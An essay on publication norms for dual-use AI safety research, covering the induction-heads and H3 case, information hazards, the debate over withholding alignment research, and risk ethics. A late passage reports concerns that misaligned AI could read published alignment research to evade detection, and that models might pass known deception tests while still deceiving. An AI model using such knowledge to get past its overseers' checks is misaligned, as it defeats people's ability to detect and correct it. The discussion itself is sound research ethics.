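# Harm-avoidance norms for dual-use AI safety research

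## How safety research can do harm

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but a finding about how a model works may also help someone build a stronger model, bring a product to market sooner or attack a system already in use. Researchers and writers on AI risk therefore disagree about which safety work to do and which results to publish. Their positions range from withholding anything that might do harm to publishing everything.

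Suppose a researcher works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. She wants to know how a language model picks up a pattern from its prompt, because understanding how a model works makes it easier to check for dangerous behaviour. She finds the mechanism and sees that a simpler design could do the same job with a fifth less computation. If she publishes, other safety researchers and every company that trains large models can build on the finding. If she doesn't, companies can't use it to train models with less computation, but other safety researchers can't learn from it either.

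Something close to this has happened. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described small components inside Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. These components, called induction heads, complete repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A comes up again. The researchers proposed, on evidence they called preliminary and indirect, that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They presented this kind of reverse engineering as one possible way to make models safer.

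A few months later Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to design a new model layer. Transformers rely on attention, which compares each token (a word or piece of a word) with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry a running summary of the text forward, which takes less computation, but they predicted language less well. To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests similar to those in the induction-heads work. The first asked for the symbol that followed a special marker, and the second asked for the value that went with a given key. Attention scored 100% on both. On the marker test, one existing state space design scored 36% and another scored 7%, compared with 5% for guessing. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs could neither remember what came after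 a particular token nor compare tokens across a text. They built a layer called H3 to do both, and it scored 100% on the marker test and 99.8% on the key test.

The gain carried over to real text, at least in small models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer and 19.6 for a hybrid that kept two attention layers. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) then extended the tests and used them to design another layer that needs less computation. They reported that it matched a Transformer of about 355 million parameters with 20% less training computation, though their published figures give closer to 18%, and a smaller pair of models showed almost no saving.

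Interpretability's contribution to this is less clear than the story suggests. The older state space design that had barely beaten chance on the marker test had a perplexity of 24.0, but adding two attention layers lowered it to 19.8, almost level with the H3 hybrid. Most of the improvement in the hybrids therefore came from adding attention. The benefit of the insight from induction heads is clearer in the models without attention, where H3 closed most of the gap.

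On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had until then been mostly theoretical. It added that the two papers would probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and that this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. The second prediction now looks less likely to hold. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), many released models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, interleave a few standard attention layers with many layers of linear attention, a method that needs less computation and loosely inspired H3. This similarity doesn't show that the models' design came from H3, and *Who Asks, Who Answers* cites other work for the hybrid design.

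The real case also differs from the invented one in who found the application, which matters for any rule about publishing. The researcher in the example sees the cheaper design herself, whereas the team at Anthropic published a finding about mechanisms and other people worked out how to use it.

### Dual use and information hazards

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. A project can meet this definition and still do damage, because the definition depends only on the project's aim. Research is dual-use if its results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

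The phrase "dual use" first described technologies with both civilian and military applications. AI safety took its sense of the term from biology. In 2012 two teams published experiments in which they altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. The teams said the work would help prepare for a pandemic, but critics said it increased the risk of one. The dispute delayed publication by some months, and the United States government later froze funding for some experiments of this kind until 2017. Almost any tool can be misused, so the category needs a limit. American policy uses a narrower term, dual-use research of concern, for work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that others could use directly to harm public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

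The philosopher Nick Bostrom put biology and AI under one heading. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Several of his types bear on safety research:

- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard needs no specifics. The bare thought of a fission bomb, or the news that one works, may be guidance enough for a capable developer.
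- An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public. Defenders who concentrate on their worst weaknesses also tell an attacker where to look.
- A development hazard comes from progress in a whole field. Bostrom's examples include DNA synthesis and artificial intelligence.

He noted that studying a risk could do more harm than good, though he expected such study to reduce the risk on balance. He also warned that clumsy suppression backfires, since an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the secret is valuable.

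Later writers clarified the vocabulary. *What are information hazards?* stresses that the term refers to a risk, so a paper can be an information hazard without ever hurting anyone. It also says that applying the label to all of biology would help nobody. The word "exfohazard" comes from a forum post, *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, and means information that helps the person who learns it but harms everyone else if it spreads widely.

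### Four routes to harm

Direct harm results from using the published result itself, in a way that someone could describe in advance. Indirect harm depends on a chain of other people's later choices, such as investing faster or competing harder. The distinction is not always clear, but it considerably affects what a researcher can reasonably foresee.

Safety research can raise AI capabilities, as in the H3 case. When this effect is unintended, it is called a capabilities externality. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models and urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to improvement, so some researchers seek the gains that others consider an externality. The harm is indirect, because cheaper training injures people only if somebody uses the savings to build a stronger system, or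 to build it sooner, and that system does damage.

*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* adds talent, funding and publicity as non-technical ways that safety work can have harmful side effects. It holds that safety activity contributed to varying extents to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its disputed technical examples include RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers), interpretability and testing models for dangerous abilities. Even so, it tentatively puts the chance that AI safety has done net good so far at perhaps 60%.

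Misuse is the most direct route to harm. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, testers have to elicit that ability, and an attacker who reads their method can apply it as written. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some of this testing as an area of mutual interest but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

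Alignment research, which tries to make systems pursue what people intend, raises a broader misuse worry. A model that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user as well. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a tradeoff that depends on the technique, and argues that alignment does not by definition imply a high risk of misuse. It names robustness research as a good candidate for easing the tradeoff, and asks that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risks. This harm is less direct than that of a published attack method, because it also depends on who gets control of the system.

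Safety work can also make products easier to sell. A household robot that sometimes injures children has no market, but once its maker fixes the fault, it sells, and the revenue pays for a more powerful successor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that uncertainty about safety is holding back adoption. It gives this as a reason for a shared research agenda, but this also implies that research that removes the uncertainty will speed up adoption. The harm is indirect because it depends on how customers, investors and rival firms respond.

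Safety research can raise the public's risk if it leads a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company will release a system once it puts the chance of a disaster below 10%, while the people exposed to that disaster would accept only 1%. At 20%, the company keeps the system in the laboratory, where we assume it harms nobody. Safety research then lowers the chance to 5%, and the company releases it. Although the system is four times safer, the public's risk has risen from zero to 5%, which is more than people would accept. If the company would have released the system at 20% anyway, the same research would have cut the public's risk by three quarters. Whether the research raises or lowers that risk therefore depends on whether it changes the decision to release.

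Partly successful alignment might make some bad outcomes worse than outright failure. A very powerful system that escapes human control may kill people if its goals have nothing to do with them, whereas one that has learned that people must stay alive, but not that they should be free or content, may keep them in conditions they would hate. This is the most speculative of the routes. It is at least as plausible that values closer to human ones do less damage, in which case every partial success helps. The harm is also indirect, since it depends on others building and deploying a very powerful system that uses the technique.

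### A scale of norms

Under the strict norm, nobody does or publishes research that might cause any harm. Leake (2024) comes close to this norm on publication, saying in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that basically all ideas and research about AI are potentially exfohazardous (harmful if widely known). Leake's reasons are part of the case for withholding by default.

The minimal-externalities rule is less demanding. Under it, safety researchers choose work that measurably avoids advancing general capabilities, such as a method that improves a safety score without changing scores on general tests.

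The weighing norm permits research whose expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. People who accept it can still disagree sharply, especially about how much indirect harm to count.

Under openness without review, researchers publish by default and nobody checks the results for danger first. The nearest precedent is computer security. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), that community has overwhelmingly defended work on dual-use security and privacy tools, because the functions that can be misused also protect dissidents and journalists, and because people have to study the harms to limit them. The paper says this judgement depends on context, and claims only that AI may have useful parallels.

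The researcher with the cheaper design would act differently under each norm. Under the strict norm, she stops because her work might do harm. Under the minimal-externalities rule, she measures how much her finding improves models in general, and probably moves to another project. If she weighs benefits against harms, she has to guess both how much other safety researchers would gain and how much sooner dangerous systems would arrive. Under openness, she posts the paper.

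Bostrom did not choose between restriction and free inquiry. But he suggested that the strongest reason for uncompromising openness might itself be an information hazard, namely that convenient exceptions could erode fragile norms of truth-seeking.

Doing research and publishing it are separate decisions. A laboratory may need to know what an attacker could do with its model, and it can test this without circulating the method. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* points to ways of distributing research that carry less risk than publication. Not doing the work removes the chance of a leak, but the laboratory loses what it would have learned.

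The machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked for practical guidelines covering both decisions. He did so in *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal from the time of the dual-use controversy over the language model GPT-2. He thought the prevailing view was that people working on AI safety, at least within mainstream machine learning, shouldn't worry much about their effect on capabilities, and that new researchers might even advance capabilities to build their careers. He thought the best argument for this view was that somebody else would probably do the same work anyway, likely within six months.

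Krueger mostly agreed. He had moved away from some ambitious capabilities projects because of the concern, and each time he saw someone else carry out the idea soon afterwards. It bothered him that, as far as he knew, nobody had examined the question systematically, so the consensus could plausibly rest on groupthink and on researchers' wish to continue their work. He suggested that one to four people look into it, for up to two years if it proved tractable. Their guidelines would help a safety researcher decide when to be concerned about advancing capabilities, how serious the concern was, and whether to forgo the project or only publish the results differently.

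## The case for withholding research by default

Krueger wanted guidelines on when researchers should hold back. In May 2024, Leake proposed a much simpler rule on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. She proposed that people share ideas, insights and results about AI only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. She added that no infrastructure for this existed, so for now people should keep their work to themselves.

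Leake is an alignment researcher who co-founded Orthogonal, a group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. She sees AI development as a race between people trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and a much smaller number trying to work out how to give it the right goals. She fears that superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone. In her view, what matters is which group finishes first, so a researcher about to publish should ask whether the result will help alignment more than it helps capabilities.

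She thinks the answer is almost always no, for four reasons:

- It is hard to tell in advance which results will make things better.
- Building an aligned superintelligence is considerably harder than building any superintelligence at all. Every alignment design is a few changes away from an unaligned one, and no alignment plan fails harmlessly if people botch it.
- Many more people are working on capabilities than on alignment, and they have much more money.
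- Alignment researchers already have more of the ideas they need. If people who care about alignment tend to think more clearly, they are more likely to have worked out for themselves whatever a new paper would tell them, so the paper mostly informs the other side.

There are good arguments for withholding research by default. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) points out that a published result is very hard to take back, and that most people in machine learning either want to improve capabilities or have career reasons to do so. One of Leake's supporters argued that developers keep the profits from more useful AI while everyone bears the risk, so research that makes models do what their developers want attracts money for more powerful models. Another compared AI to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In computer security, defenders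 can often repair a flaw soon after someone discloses it, but nobody yet has a comparable defence against dangerous AI, so on this view researchers should be slower to publish.

### Uncertain effects and small ones

Leake is probably right that researchers can't easily tell which results will help, as the H3 case shows. But uncertainty alone isn't a reason to withhold research. A reader objected that people should publish anything that helps alignment more in expectation, however unsure they are, and Leake agreed. She said she had wanted people to weigh the decision, because many either don't do so or overestimate the benefits of publishing.

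That answer changes her position considerably. The post ends by telling readers to post only what improves people's judgement, which is close to the strict norm. In her reply, she accepts the weighing norm and disagrees with other researchers only about what the result will be. The case for silence then depends on her other premises, because not knowing whether a paper will do harm is no reason to think it will.

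The post also claims that the direction of an effect matters far more than its size. On this view, publishing a result that helps capabilities more than alignment is wrong even when the difference is tiny, because the chance of catastrophe depends on many small contributions. In a comment about donations, Leake says she concentrates on direction because she thinks the hard part is finding projects that reduce the chance of catastrophe at all, when so many might increase it.

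If a researcher knows that publishing a paper would do net harm, and withholding it has no downside, even a small harm is reason enough to withhold it. Usually, though, a paper has both good and bad effects, and she has to estimate the size of each to tell whether the net effect is good or bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper has a 90% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by one day and a 10% chance of bringing working alignment forward by 20 days. On average, it brings dangerous AI forward by 0.9 days and alignment forward by 2 days, a net gain of 1.1 days for alignment. A researcher who considered only the more likely outcome would withhold a paper she ought to publish.

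The size of a leak matters even more if a few papers account for most of the effect. Hobbhahn and Chan think both the harms and the benefits of research follow this pattern, with most insights leading to little and a few changing a whole field. A researcher who treats every small leak as seriously as a large one will be cautious mostly about papers that make no difference, and she will lose the feedback and collaboration that publishing brings. One commenter pointed out that if no help to capabilities is acceptable, nobody can discuss AI in a group at all.

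Leake has a better answer to people who say they are only repeating what is already public. Public information may have attracted little attention, so pointing people to it can still do harm. Bostrom's attention hazard is the same idea. A writer in a related discussion similarly argued that a result isn't safe just because few people have read it, since the first team to build human-level AI will probably search obscure papers for whatever it lacks.

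### Who gains more from a published result

Few could deny that aligned superintelligence is at least as hard to build as superintelligence of any kind, since an aligned superintelligence is itself a superintelligence. People disagree about how much harder it is. One reply was that weaker systems will come first and give engineers time to solve the problem in steps.

Leake infers from the difficulty of alignment that it needs more sequential work, meaning steps that must be done one after another. Extra researchers can't speed up such work much, so she would rather have more time than more collaborators. This is her answer to how anyone will solve alignment if nobody publishes. She accepts that solving it without publishing would be harder, but thinks this would still be better than the present situation.

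But extra time helps only if people use it well. Another reply predicted that if everyone worried about catastrophe stopped publishing, the amount of useful research would fall sharply. A withheld result can also lose its value. One commenter imagined a researcher who finds a way to make a language model apply what it knows in one context to almost every other context, and who keeps the method secret because it would make models more capable. Two years later, a more advanced model proposes safety measures that are convincing but inadequate. Everyone adopts them, and nobody pays attention when the researcher finally publishes.

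Capabilities research also has more people and money, but that gap can just as easily favour publishing. Suppose that a result saves each field 1,000 working days, and that researchers can divide the work evenly. A capabilities field of 1,000 people then finishes one day sooner, while a safety field of 100 people finishes ten days sooner. The example is too simple. A larger field is also more likely to contain someone who spots an unexpected use, and if alignment really is sequential, the safety field can't divide its work so neatly. Still, it shows that capabilities don't necessarily gain more from a paper just because more people work on them. One reply used the same gap to argue that silence would slow safety work far more than capabilities. Leake answered a related point, that safety researchers don't have better ideas than the leading companies, by saying that their ideas only need to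 be reasonably good. That explains how their papers could help capabilities, but it doesn't show that capabilities gain more than safety does.

The remaining premise, that alignment researchers need fewer outside ideas than capabilities researchers do, is therefore the important one, and it drew the strongest objections. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, agreed that people should be careful but thought that following Leake's advice would seriously hurt alignment. He argued that she greatly underestimates how hard it is to find an idea that improves capabilities. He said that most machine-learning papers contribute nothing, and that capabilities researchers have learned to ignore ideas that lack strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone they respect. In his view, ideas are plentiful, but people lack "the knowledge of which ideas are actually correct". Another commenter supported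 him with examples from the field's history, in which some standard training techniques worked for reasons their inventors had arguably got wrong, and many clever theories turned out to be useless.

Gao's objection works well against withholding speculation but less well against withholding experimental results, because a careful experiment supplies the evidence that he says people lack. Fu and colleagues took a described mechanism and a kind of test from the interpretability literature. The commenter who supported Gao made a similar exception, asking researchers to reconsider publishing a cheap way to improve training if they had confirmed that it worked. Leake groups speculation with results, but they call for different treatment, because a forum post full of untested ideas probably does little for capabilities, while a paper with a working method might do a lot.

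Lawrence Chan, who had written with Hobbhahn the year before about publishing interpretability research, thought that he and Leake disagreed on three questions. One was how much alignment work helps with alignment. If none of it did, or if it were all capabilities work labeled as alignment, he would agree that people should stop publishing it, and might even want them to stop doing it. Leake seemed to him to assume in much of her argument that alignment work was like this, and he asked her to argue for that openly.

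They also disagreed about how often alignment work accidentally advances capabilities. Chan thought there were very few cases, if any, which he expected because people who study one problem usually make more progress on it than on a neighbouring one. If Leake was withholding examples because they were dangerous, he thought that naming a few would persuade enough people to be worth the risk, or that a trusted third party could check them. If the danger lay in rare breakthroughs, he thought she still had to give some reason to expect one. Chan's "if any" is too strong, because he and Hobbhahn themselves cite two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed that the induction-heads work was a core motivation.

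Chan's last objection is the strongest against the idea that alignment researchers need less from others. Leake writes as though research consisted of clear thinking plus ideas from outside. Chan replies that this leaves out experiments, which make up most capabilities work and a good part of alignment work. A capabilities researcher with a new idea can train a model and see whether its predictions improve, but someone with a theory about how an AI might come to deceive its developers has no such test and can be wrong for a long time without finding out. Alignment researchers therefore probably need others' criticism more than capabilities researchers do.

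Judging by this exchange, Chan has the stronger argument. Leake offers no evidence that alignment researchers think more clearly, and even if they do, clear thinking can't replace a missing experiment. Without the premise that they think more clearly, her other premises give a researcher reasons to worry about particular results but don't show that a typical result does more harm than good.

### Which research, and which researchers

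The first commenter on the post objected to secrecy itself, arguing that you can't think about aligning AI without thinking about AI, and that a civilisation's ablest people can't do their best thinking if they are afraid to discuss the subject. The commenter also couldn't find a principled way to decide who counts as a trusted alignment researcher. Generating music with AI is plainly capabilities work. It won't end the world, but it brings money and attention to AI. Anyone who condemned it for that reason would have to explain why it was all right for Alan Turing or Charles Babbage to publish.

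A supporter of the post replied that trustworthy researchers are those who are careful about the long-term effects of their work. That is sensible to want in a colleague, but it doesn't help a stranger identify one, and even careful people can't foresee every use of their findings.

For Leake, whether research should be published depends on its subject. When a reader asked her what was good to publish, she named work on outer alignment, which concerns what goal an AI should have, as opposed to inner alignment, which concerns how to make it adopt that goal. Her list included decision theory, corrigibility (how to build an AI that accepts correction) and QACI, her scheme for specifying an AI's goal mathematically. Her rule permits her own line of research, but that doesn't make it wrong, since a company training a chatbot probably has little use for a mathematical definition of an ideal goal.

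The exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that the size of a contribution to capabilities doesn't matter. One reader objected that research on agency also makes small contributions to capabilities, and that if small contributions count, someone has to show that these papers help alignment more than they help capabilities. Leake conceded that an irresponsible company might use even this work to speed up development.

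Exempting research just because it does nothing for capabilities has another problem. In another discussion, a writer imagined a method that completely solves one part of alignment, such as outer alignment, but does nothing about deception. If a company mistakes it for a solution to the whole problem, it may build a dangerous system that it would otherwise have put off. Leake would publish this kind of work.

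### Soares's later threshold

About a year earlier, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed a narrower rule, urging interpretability researchers to stop publishing once their findings could significantly advance the frontier. He supported interpretability research and considered it some of the best work that many people could pursue in small steps, but he thought that understanding modern AI might let capabilities researchers build much stronger systems.

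He guessed that the field wasn't close to that point. He thought it still needed to grow, and that secrecy would hinder it. But he expected that if interpretability ever succeeded well enough to make a real difference to humanity's chances, it would produce serious capabilities improvements before it made anyone safe, so researchers would have to start keeping their work private before then. He left that judgement to them, and said it was much more important to stop people publishing direct capabilities research.

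Soares and Leake disagree mainly about the default. Leake would withhold nearly everything now, whereas Soares would publish until there was a specific reason to stop. Soares's ideal was closer to Leake's position than his practical advice was. In a statement that Hobbhahn and Chan collected, he wrote that if he had magical powers of coordination, he would create a large interpretability community that shared its research freely among members and kept it from everyone else.

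His rule avoids most of the objections to hers. It doesn't depend on safety researchers needing less from outside than capabilities researchers do, and it lets a young field recruit people and check its results. But it's hard to notice when the time has come, because a researcher may not recognise a dangerous finding until someone else has used it. Hobbhahn and Chan add that five harmless publications are no evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless, so a good record could make the field overconfident just as the risk was rising.

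Their own proposal is to share riskier research with fewer people. A foundational insight that might change how companies design or train models would go first to a few trusted people. They are less worried about probing, which tests whether a network's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, because it rarely suggests a better design. Publishing another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. A researcher could apply this rule today without judging how close the field is to Soares's threshold.

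### One body of knowledge

Soares's warning depends on a link between understanding a network and improving it. Among the opinions Hobbhahn and Chan gathered, Lucius Bushnaq's ties the two especially closely. He thought interpretability had done little for capabilities because it still worked very poorly. He guessed that to align a model and detect deception, researchers would have to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code with no training, that performed about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who knew that much could probably build far better models, since people had arrived at current designs largely by guesswork.

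A comment under the post, very close to Bushnaq's view, argues that the science of neural networks is one body of knowledge, like quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. On this view, a finding helps alignment and capabilities in roughly equal proportion, so interpretability research that is safe to publish explains little and therefore does little for alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan also think the two kinds of usefulness are probably proportional.

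If everything useful for alignment is also useful for capabilities, the minimal-externalities rule would make a researcher avoid everything useful for alignment. But this overlap doesn't support Soares's advice to publish weak results and withhold strong ones. Suppose that every unit of help to alignment brings *k* units of help to capabilities, on a common scale. A result worth *u* to alignment then has a net value of *u* − *ku*, or *u*(1 − *k*). If *k* is below 1, publishing does good, and stronger results do more good. If *k* is above 1, publishing even weak results does harm.

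His advice makes more sense if interpretability helps improve models before it helps align them. The comment about quantum mechanics also says that strong AI is easier to reach than aligned AI, so whoever solves alignment will have worked out most of what goes into strong AI on the way. If so, there might be a period when interpretability explains enough to improve a model but not enough to align one, and publishing would become dangerous only once that period began.

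The historical evidence for such a period is thin. According to Hobbhahn and Chan, most advances in capabilities have come from broad insights and trial and error, without a detailed understanding of networks, though H3 is a partial exception. This pattern fits the idea that capabilities are easier to reach than alignment, and it suggests that companies can do without interpretability findings.

Not every kind of understanding makes a model better. Stephen Casper, another researcher Hobbhahn and Chan asked, said that many ways of making a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, though he allowed for exceptions such as model-editing tools. Probing is another counterexample to the idea that safety and capability gains are strictly proportional, because a reliable sign that a model is lying would be very useful for safety even if it gave no hint of how to build a stronger one.

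But companies may also want to understand their models for reasons other than building stronger ones. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that AI systems can't be used for some purposes in finance and other fields because they are opaque, so a tool that explained their behaviour could open up new markets. One commenter thought it would be better for capabilities to arrive six months earlier, if everyone could look inside their models and did, than to arrive later without such tools.

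Understanding neural networks plausibly tends to help people improve them, particularly when it comes from deep theories of how they compute. The link is much weaker for detection methods, and nobody in these exchanges measured the proportion that the argument depends on.

### Later developments

Researchers kept publishing on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), whose authors include Bushnaq and Casper, sets out the field's unsolved problems. Bushnaq had earlier said that the field should prepare for secrecy before making a dangerous discovery, perhaps with confidentiality agreements. Listing unsolved problems is compatible with that, since the danger he described would come from solving them.

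Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has since moved his group away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now works on safety problems in today's models and checks its progress on testable tasks. If other groups do the same, the deep understanding that Soares and Bushnaq worried about may be further off than they feared. But the risk remains, because methods that work on current models are also easier for a company to use immediately.

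*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* argues for strictness, but its author later added a note saying they no longer strongly support the post because they had been too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous.

By October 2025, the case for withholding had also reappeared in a different form. *Is Open Alignment Research Creating an Infohazard?* suggests that public alignment research gives misaligned AI systems an "adversarial manual" for avoiding detection. This argument doesn't depend on Leake's premises about which researchers gain more from a paper, because the AI system itself uses the information. Hobbhahn and Chan had already mentioned that future models might read about how people test them, and had doubted that any filter on what models read would be completely reliable.

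This argument supports much less secrecy than Leake wanted. A model might learn a great deal about how to pass a particular safety test from the test itself, but it would learn little from a description of how a network stores facts. Hobbhahn and Chan recommend keeping some tests unpublished for a related reason. Developers could train their models to pass the known tests for deception, and the models might still deceive in ways nobody had thought to test.

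## Whether avoiding every possible harm asks too much

People who reject the strict norm often call it too demanding. They may mean that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a piece of research, that anyone who followed the norm would have to give up most useful work, or that the norm defeats its own purpose because not doing safety research can also lead to harm. A norm can have one of these faults without the others.

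The objection that researchers can't foresee harm works against a rule that forbids research if it turns out to cause harm. The team that described induction heads probably couldn't have predicted that others would use the idea to design H3, and nobody can reliably obey a rule that depends on such unpredictable outcomes. But the strict norm forbids research that *might* cause harm. A researcher can know that her work might cause harm without predicting any particular harm, and she can obey the norm only by stopping. The problem with the norm is therefore how much it makes her give up.

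Philosophers usually call a duty too demanding when it requires too much sacrifice from the person who has it. The strict norm isn't especially harsh by that measure. A researcher who gives up interpretability can find other work, and if her papers endangered everybody, few people would think it excessive to ask her to stop writing them. Most of the harm from her quitting falls on the people her research would have protected. Her complaint would be stronger if the rule also forbade whatever she did instead.

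Whether the strict norm defeats its own purpose depends on what the purpose is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 1% chance of causing an accident and a 5% chance of preventing an equally bad one. If the purpose is to have fewer accidents, the norm fails, because forbidding a hundred such projects leads to four more accidents on average. If the purpose is only to stop researchers from causing accidents themselves, it succeeds. Leake wants humanity to survive, so she has to argue that the projects the norm forbids are usually more likely to cause an accident than to prevent one. But many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to let it happen, and they might defend the strict norm on that ground.

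### A right against every risk

Hansson (2003) points out in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* that mainstream moral theories deal with actions whose outcomes people can know beforehand. They forbid killing, but they have no rule for how high a chance of killing someone is too high. The simplest answer, forbidding anything that makes a forbidden outcome even slightly more likely, would make human society impossible according to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, because people couldn't even drive cars. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of making toast, which imposes on others a small risk of dying in a fire. Steigleder finds in *Risk and Rights* that an unlimited right against risk has entirely implausible consequences.

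A norm against risking any harm is hard to confine to AI research. A researcher who leaves the field to teach mathematics might teach someone who later builds dangerous models. If she becomes a doctor, she might injure a patient, or hit a cyclist on the way to work. Someone who applies the norm only to AI research has to explain what makes that research different. The natural answer is that its possible harms are unusually large or likely, but that answer requires weighing harms instead of avoiding all of them.

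Driving is a slightly awkward example, because crashes kill many people. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* notes that philosophers widely assume that driving is permissible but have given it little critical attention. Perhaps people should drive much less. But the argument doesn't depend on driving, since making toast and teaching mathematics also carry some risk.

Part of the trouble is that "risk" has several meanings. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) lists some of them, including an unwanted event that may or may not happen, the probability of that event, and the statistical expectation of harm, which combines the event's probability and severity. The strict norm uses the first meaning, so a remote possibility counts as much as a likely one. A defender of the norm might therefore revise it to let researchers ignore any harm that is unlikely enough.

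The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen (2019) show in *The paralysis argument* why a single probability cut-off can't determine which harms count. They imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the cut-off, of killing one person. You are about to press it when you learn that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability. You clearly ought to think again. How likely a harm has to be before it counts must therefore depend on how bad it would be. A small chance of human extinction, for example, deserves more attention than an equal chance of a minor accident.

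In lecture slides published by KTH, his university in Stockholm, Hansson calls it a myth that decisions on risk should weigh total risks against total benefits. He holds that everyone has a prima facie right not to face risks from others. A fair social system of risk-taking can override this right if it works to the advantage of the person at risk. Drivers, for instance, endanger one another, but they also get to use the roads.

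Hansson's condition is more favourable to safety research than to most commercial AI development. It explains why it would be unfair for developers to keep the profits while everyone bears the risk, even if the total benefit exceeded the total risk. Research that makes AI safer can protect the same people it endangers, but whether it does depends partly on who gets to use it. If a company keeps a safety method to itself and uses it mainly to sell more powerful systems, outsiders may bear extra risk and get little in return.

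### The Paralysis Argument

MacAskill and Mogensen's main argument is aimed at non-consequentialists who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Non-consequentialists believe that some actions are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this view of harm, together with some facts about the future, implies that people should do as little as possible. They consider that absurd, so they conclude that non-consequentialists have to give something up.

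Southan, in *Summary*, a digest of the paper, lists six assumptions:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm. It is worse to knock someone into a lake, where they drown, than to fail to rescue a stranger who is already drowning.
2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit. A driver who is hurrying to save five people may not run over one person on the way. The first assumption doesn't fully explain this, because the driver would be actively helping the five, not just failing to let them die.
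3. Providing a benefit yourself isn't much better than letting someone else provide it. If you could use the last vial of a drug to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five, you should let them have it.
4. The indirect, long-run effects of an action matter more than the effects you can foresee. Driving to the shop slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Those children go on to help and harm others, and so do their descendants.
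5. You have no reason to think that these indirect effects will do more good than harm.
6. If you stay still, you only allow what happens in the far future.

To see how these combine, suppose that a harm you do counts as minus two, a harm you allow counts as minus one, and a benefit counts as plus one whether you provide it or allow it. If your drive to the shop eventually causes 1,000 harms and 1,000 benefits, it scores minus 1,000. If you stay at home, there may be just as many of each, but you only allow them, so they cancel out and you score zero. Driving therefore scores worse, even after counting the benefit of the groceries.

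On this reasoning, a researcher can't avoid causing harm by changing jobs, because her new work would also affect who meets whom and which children are born. Anyone who defends the strict norm by saying that doing harm is worse than allowing it therefore has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't forbid nearly everything else. They can't answer that harm from AI research is indirect, because the argument is about indirect harm.

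MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them against civilians and will buy from someone else if the trader refuses. They think the trader should refuse. If they are right, a researcher isn't automatically excused because a company decides how to use her work. Nor is she automatically excused because somebody else would have done the work anyway, which Krueger considered the best argument for not worrying. But the trader knows what the dictator will do with the weapons, whereas a safety researcher usually has to guess how people will use her paper.

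Their answer to the objection that the causal chain is too complicated is less convincing. They imagine a magician who invites you to press a button on a machine with millions of parts. Nobody knows how the machine works, but the magician tells you that a particular person in the front row will die if you press the button. If you press it, you have plainly killed that person, however complicated the machine is. But in this case you know what the result will be, even though you don't know how the machine produces it, whereas a researcher doesn't know what the remote effects of a paper will be.

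MacAskill and Mogensen are less sure that staying still only allows things to happen. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. If you lie there, it seems wrong to say you merely allow the person to die. A company that has already released a dangerous model is in a somewhat similar position. If it stops studying the model's faults and people get hurt, it can't say it only failed to help. So even someone who cares only about the harm researchers do, not the harm they allow, can't assume that stopping the research is safe.

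### Ways out of paralysis

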